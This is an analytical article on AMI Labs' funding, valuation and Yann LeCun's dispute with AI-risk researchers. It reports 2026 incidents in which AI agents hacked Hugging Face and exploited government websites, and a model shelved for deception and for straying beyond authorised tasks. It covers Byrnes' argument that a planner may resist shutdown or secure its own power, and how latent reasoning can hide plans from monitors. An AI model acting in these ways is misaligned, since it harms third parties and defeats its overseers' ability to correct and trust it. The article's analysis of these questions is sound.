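Future AI systems could also combine different kinds of model. LeCun often uses the example of a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller has to get to the airport and catch a plane, and each of those steps breaks down into smaller ones, down to the muscle movements needed to stand up. He said in 2024 that nobody knew how to train a system to learn all these levels. LLMs handle the upper levels easily, since people have described them in words many times. V-JEPA 2 works near the bottom and needed photographs of the intermediate steps. A practical robot may well use both, in which case AMI would supply a component, which could be a good business but a much smaller one than replacing LLMs.

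### The price next to rivals' prices

| Company | What it builds | Completed funding | Later talks reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | JEPA world models | $1.03 billion at $3.5 billion before the new money, March 2026 | None |
| World Labs | Three-dimensional worlds | $1 billion, February 2026 | None |
| General Intuition | Agents trained on game footage | $134 million, October 2025 | About $300 million at just over $2 billion, June 2026 |
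| Physical Intelligence | Software for robots | Valued at $11.5 billion, earlier in 2026 | At least $1 billion at about $20 billion, October 2026 |
| Skild AI | Software for robots | Valued at $14 billion, January 2026 | None |
| Thinking Machines Lab | General AI models | $2 billion, June 2025 | $5–6 billion at $40 billion or more before the new money, September 2026 |

None of the three deals appears to have closed by early December 2026, so the figures in the last column are asking prices. The Thinking Machines Lab figure deserves particular caution. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* first gave the amount as at least $1 billion and later revised it to between $5 billion and $6 billion. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) attributes the detail to a briefing that Andreessen Horowitz, a shareholder, gave its own investors.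 Google DeepMind may be the strongest competitor, but it is missing from the table because it has no separate valuation.

AMI has a lower valuation than Physical Intelligence, and neither company has revenue. However, outside developers can already run Physical Intelligence's models on their own robots, and World Labs has a public product, Marble, which it has demonstrated for games, film effects and robotics. Skild says its annual sales have passed $100 million, which would make its January valuation about 140 times sales. AMI would need roughly $32 million in annual sales to justify its valuation at the same ratio.

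The famous names among AMI's backers are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of them are investing across the field. Jeff Bezos has also invested in Physical Intelligence. Nvidia builds its own world models, and it would put $2.5 billion to $3 billion into Thinking Machines Lab if that deal goes through, well over twice the size of AMI's round.

A rough calculation shows what an investor has to believe. Suppose the backers want 15% a year for eight years, which triples their money, and suppose later fundraising halves their share of the company. With a starting value of $4.53 billion including the new money, AMI's chance of success multiplied by its value if it succeeds must come to

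4.53 × 3.06 × 2 ≈ $28 billion.

A 3% chance of AMI becoming a trillion-dollar company would justify the price. If success means becoming a $100 billion supplier of components for robots and factories, the chance has to be 28%, which is hard to defend for a laboratory without a product. The price makes sense mainly to investors who share LeCun's largest ambitions or expect to sell their shares to others who do.

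### The bubble worry

LeBrun joked that every company would soon be calling itself a world-model company. By June 2026 LeCun was complaining that the term was becoming a buzzword, and Fei-Fei Li of World Labs called it one of the "most overloaded terms in AI". The term now covers game worlds, film effects and controllers for machinery, which have few customers in common. Companies that share a fashionable label can push up one another's valuations, so AMI's discount to other world-model companies may only mean that it is less overpriced. According to ClawBeat, the leading companies are hiding their plans to avoid attracting competitors, and even the head of Physicl, which supplies them with data, knows little about how they will use it. This secrecy is sensible, but it makes the valuations harder to judge because outsiders cannot tell whether a company has a plan.

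AMI also faces risk from the wider market. *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (Reuters, November 2026) reports the Bank's warning that AI financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that share prices still look "stretched" on some measures. The warning is largely about borrowing by huge cloud companies. AMI raised its money by selling shares, so it would keep that money in a crash. The money would last about five years if AMI spent $200 million a year, or about two and a half at $400 million. A crash would hurt AMI if it needed a second funding round while investors were facing losses elsewhere. A startup that plans years of research before any sales is more exposed to this risk than one with paying customers.

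A failure would also hurt some investors more than others. It would hardly affect Nvidia, but it might hurt Greycroft, a far smaller investor. The investment is defensible as a small, speculative part of a large portfolio, especially for someone already heavily invested in LLM companies. It is too risky as a large holding because it relies on one unproven method and one small team.

### Results to watch for

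The strongest evidence for the backers' case would be a JEPA model that runs a customer's machine for months, copes with worn parts and drifting sensors, and outperforms a generative model given the same data and computing power. The most serious weakness of V-JEPA 2 is that it relies on researchers to supply photographs of a task's intermediate steps. A robot that worked out those steps itself would overcome this weakness.

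Believers in LLMs need to show progress on physical tasks comparable to that in mathematics and software. The clearest evidence would be a robot with an LLM-based controller that loads the dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen after one demonstration. More proofs or longer software tasks would add little to the case.

If Google DeepMind, Nvidia or World Labs signs up manufacturers while AMI still says it is in a research phase, those who doubted the company will have been right, even though LeCun was right about world models. Departures among his senior researchers would also support the doubters. A second funding round at a higher valuation would be weak evidence for either side, because AMI closed its first round without a product.

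## What it means to fund a sceptic of existential risk

LeCun denies that AI could wipe out humanity, but he does not claim that today's systems are safe. AMI Labs advertises its technology for uses "where reliability, controllability, and safety really matter". Its investors have therefore backed a company that sells safety engineering and is led by someone who thinks the people most worried about AI are badly wrong.

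### What LeCun believes

In an interview published on 1 October 2026, LeCun told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about extinction. He said he had "zero concerns" about that year's incidents of AI agents going rogue, including one in July in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents had done what people asked of them, but their sandboxes (the sealed-off environments meant to contain them) were "leaky and horribly designed".

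LeCun thinks warnings about existential risk do harm. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he says that some high school students are depressed because they have read that AI will cause human extinction. He blames effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement that has long worried about AI, and told Forlini that it was "super toxic". He also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "completely deluded". Amodei denies being an effective altruist.

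LeCun's scepticism predates AMI. *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reports that he was already calling the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" in June 2023. The investors' money is therefore not the source of his opinion, although he now has a financial interest in it.

He gives several reasons for it. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he said that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress will come gradually in many fields, which rules out the sudden arrival of an all-powerful machine, as reported by 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate. He also expects future systems to be "controllable and safe by design, not by fine-tuning", as he put it in a 2025 talk transcribed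 in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*

The argument that AI is not smart enough to pose an existential risk holds only until AI gains the abilities that LeCun says are missing, and AMI exists to build them. He told an audience at Brown University that agents unable to predict the results of their actions "might be dangerous". An agent that predicts them well will make fewer blunders, but it will also be better at achieving whatever its goal specifies. If AMI succeeds, LeCun's case will depend mostly on the guardrails.

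### Hinton, Bengio and Byrnes

Geoffrey Hinton told BBC Radio 4 in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%. *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio fears machines with "preservation goals" of their own and thinks they could threaten humanity's survival within ten years. But Bengio told Goldman (2026) in January that his research had made him more optimistic "by a big margin".

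Bengio's research is closer to LeCun's than their public disagreement suggests. His non-profit, LawZero, is developing an AI designed to be honest, which could serve as a guardrail for other systems, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Both men want an agent's actions checked before it takes them, but Bengio does not assume that the check will be ready in time.

The most detailed criticism of LeCun's own design comes from Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. LeCun's 2022 paper gives the machine an "intrinsic cost", a hard-wired function that measures its discomfort as a single number. He suggested that the function include pain, hunger (a low battery), curiosity, and pleasure at the joy of nearby humans. He wanted it to be unchangeable so that the machine could not drift towards bad behaviour.

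Byrnes replies that a cost function can be permanent and still be wrong. If a machine is designed to keep its battery full and predicts that people may not recharge it, it has a reason to secure its own power supply. A machine with a harmless goal, such as designing a better solar cell, likewise has a reason to prevent people from switching it off before it finishes. Neither machine needs a drive to dominate, so the argument in *Don't Fear the Terminator* does not answer this objection.

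Kindness is hard to build into the cost function. Byrnes imagines paying people to label video frames by whether the humans in them look happy, training a network on the labels, and freezing it inside the cost function. A capable planner might then score well by keeping people drugged and grateful, or by making films that fool the network. The network would be least reliable in situations unlike its training data, and the planner would have an incentive to seek them out.

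Byrnes calls this problem unsolved but not impossible, and works on it full time. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to him, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might solve it. The objection concerns a machine that can invent technologies and reason about people, and V-JEPA 2 is far from being able to do either.

### A guardrail that works as written

A much simpler machine can show where the two sides differ. Suppose a controller is designed to run a chemical reactor on as little energy as possible, and a guardrail rejects every plan with a predicted temperature above 200°C. The controller evaluates 300 plans, all of which would actually heat the reactor to 205°C. The world model's temperature predictions have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 5°C.

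A dangerous plan gets through if the model underestimates its temperature by at least 5°C, which has a probability of about 16%. So about 48 of the 300 dangerous plans get through. If they use less energy than the safe plans, the controller will carry out one of them, even though the guardrail is working as its designers specified.

An engineer would add a safety margin, but it protects the reactor only while the engineers know how wrong the model can be. With the limit at 190°C, a dangerous plan gets through only if the model is wrong by 15°C, or three standard deviations, and on average 0.4 of the 300 plans do. If a valve wears out and the standard deviation triples to 15°C, the required error is only one standard deviation, and about 48 dangerous plans get through again.

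A margin doesn't help if the cost function leaves something out. Suppose the plan with the lowest score keeps the reactor cool but vents fumes towards a school. If the cost function has no term for fumes, it won't penalise the plan for them. The engineers can add a term and a fume sensor after the first complaint, but the plan with the lowest score may then be to vent where there is no sensor.

LeCun answers that these are engineering problems. In Seoul he said that goal-driven systems could check safety constraints before acting, and that building them would not be simple but was achievable, according to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he also says that AI systems should learn to predict how reliable their own predictions are. This would help with the worn valve, because the controller could widen its margin or call a person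 when its forecasts became unreliable. But in that conversation he presents the ability as a source of curiosity that should lead the machine to try uncertain actions and learn from the results, and a reactor controller should avoid such actions.

LeCun's best answer to the problem of costs omitted from an AI's objective is that people will direct the system and correct it gradually. He often compares AI with jetliners, which engineers made very safe without a proof that they would never crash. That is persuasive for a reactor, where a failure is local and engineers can learn from it. Byrnes is worried about a planner so capable that nobody gets to correct its first serious failure. The dispute is therefore about whether engineers will learn enough from small failures before a very large one becomes possible. LeCun's confidence that progress will be gradual is a forecast, and guardrails do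 not make it more likely to come true. He has also said that designing guardrails is "not a solved problem", according to the session report in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025).

### Overseeing plans that are not in words

LeCun wants machines to search for solutions in an abstract space of representations, not in language. Many LLMs write out their reasoning before they act, so people or other models can check it for signs of trouble. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-authored, calls this a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. It warns that developers could lose it by moving to models that reason in continuous internal representations, the kind of reasoning LeCun recommends.

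Written reasoning is an imperfect guide to how a model reached its answer, though. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

A JEPA planner represents its candidate actions, predicted outcomes and costs as separate quantities, so a monitor could check each one before the machine moves. These studies did not test JEPA planners, so the rest of this paragraph is inference. Oversight should be easier than with an LLM when engineers know which quantities matter and can read them out of the representation. In LeWorldModel, they could read out a gripper's position but barely its rotation. Oversight should be harder when nobody thought to look for the danger, because almost any reader would be alarmed by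 a plain sentence about deceiving a supervisor but would not recognise the same plan encoded in 192 numbers. LeCun's approach therefore looks more useful for overseeing a factory controller than a general-purpose agent.

### The incidents of 2026

LeCun is right that better security would have prevented some of the year's incidents. Forlini reports that an OpenAI safety researcher also named AI labs' poor grasp of cybersecurity as a main reason AI might do great harm. In Seoul, LeCun similarly attributed AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms to inexperienced companies and holes in their sandboxes.

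But his remark that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" helps his critics more than him. If an agent pursues an assigned goal by hacking another company, its instructions left out something people care about. A stronger sandbox would contain the agent without correcting its goal. In October, Anthropic reported that some of its agents had illegally exploited flaws in government websites. *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) concludes that hard guarantees from the technology are "practically impossible" and that society should regulate how people use it.

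Poor sandboxing is an even weaker explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that OpenAI decided not to release after it fell short in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) cites reports of more deception and of difficulty staying within authorised tasks, which are faults in the model's behaviour. But OpenAI found these faults in testing before release, which is how LeCun says safety engineering should work.

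All these systems are built on LLMs, and the incidents support what LeCun has said for years, that fine-tuning cannot fully control LLMs. They also make it hard to have "zero concerns", though they do not show that AI is about to cause extinction. They do not show that a planner with fixed cost functions would behave better either, since nobody has tested one at a comparable level of ability.

### Whether his investors dismiss the risk

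Some of AMI's best-known backers have also funded research on existential risk and companies that take it seriously. One of them, Nvidia, agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, almost ten times the size of AMI's round.

Eric Schmidt, who has supported LeCun's company, is an even clearer case. He invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, treats loss of control over AI as a threat to national security. His philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Sciences, funds research on AI safety and was among the first donors to LawZero, Bengio's non-profit.

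An investor can back AMI without sharing LeCun's view of extinction risk. Greycroft, HV Capital and SBVA all gave other reasons for investing. An investor who fears LLMs might fund AMI hoping that its designs will be easier to control. Some of the 71 listed backers may well agree with LeCun about the risk, but their investment is not evidence that they do.

### The balance of money

The round is much smaller than the sums going to companies whose leaders warn about AI, but much larger than charitable spending on safety. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about $81 billion, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026). LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from donors, Be Giant reports. Total philanthropic spending on AI safety was very roughly $100 million a year in the mid-2020s, though the figure depends heavily on what counts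 as safety.

| | Amount | Relative to AMI's round |
|---|---|---|
| AMI's seed round | $1.03 billion | 1 |
| Anthropic's share sale | $81 billion | 79 |
| LawZero's starting funds | $40 million | 0.04 |
| Philanthropic spending on AI safety, per year | About $100 million | 0.1 |

These sums do not fund opposing sides in the debate over extinction risk. Anthropic will spend much of its money on making AI more powerful, which many people worried about extinction see as part of the danger. AMI will spend its money on world models, not on campaigning against safety research. If AMI spent a tenth of the round on making guardrails reliable, it would match about a year of philanthropic spending on AI safety, but it has not announced such a budget.

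Anthropic's listing could affect funding for AI safety research far more than AMI's round, because two of Anthropic's earliest investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, are also among the largest donors to AI safety.

### LeCun's political weight

LeCun has used his position to argue against restrictions on AI. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal", according to the French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. He compared blocking the technology to resisting the printing press. His main political fear is that a few companies will control the AI assistants people rely on for information. In Seoul he rejected calls to slow AI development, which 박 links to warnings from Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

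Three days later, 59 scientists and business leaders published The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter to the heads of the EU's governments and institutions. They asked for "binding simplification" of the EU's digital rules and a dedicated sum for AI in its 2028–2034 budget. Euronews' *Europe's AI leaders warn the window to compete is closing* (2026) names LeCun first among those behind the appeal.

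The signatories say that Europe must always protect human safety and fundamental rights, and some of the rules they want simplified cover areas such as company registration and stock options. But they also want "freedom from stifling regulation", which fits poorly with LeCun's jetliner comparison, since aircraft became safe partly because regulators could ground them. According to Digital Watch, Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed LeCun in 2025, pointed out that aviation is highly regulated and AI is not.

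AMI also stands to gain from the letter. The signatories want governments to act as "anchor customers" for European technology, and they want the EU to direct its existing IT budgets to European AI providers. AMI is a European AI company with a French state fund among its shareholders.

The funding has probably helped LeCun's standing in Europe, because he can now speak as the founder of a European company rather than as an employee of an American one. Most of his influence still comes from his scientific reputation, which he had long before AMI. The letter does not appear to have changed any law so far, and because it had 59 signatories, any such change would be hard to credit to LeCun.

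### What the law requires of AMI

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). AMI has no known revenue, so these duties will not apply to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks. Its incident reporting, basic transparency and whistleblower rules also cover smaller developers that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. LeWorldModel needed less than a ten-millionth of that, but AMI could afford to exceed 10²⁶. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million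 chip-hours and cost around $140 million, less than a seventh of the round.

The EU's AI Act matters more to AMI Labs, which is based in Paris. It largely exempts research and development before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. It also places duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the European Commission's 2025 guidelines identify such models mainly by their ability to generate language, images or video. A JEPA model outputs representations, so it may well fall outside that definition even if it becomes very capable.

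The EU AI Act is more likely to apply to AMI because of how customers use its systems. Medical devices and safety systems for critical infrastructure can count as high-risk uses, which require risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

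AMI does not appear to have published a safety policy. On its website, it promises plans "subject to safety guardrails", but customers need to know who will choose those guardrails, how AMI will test them, and what results would stop it from releasing a system.
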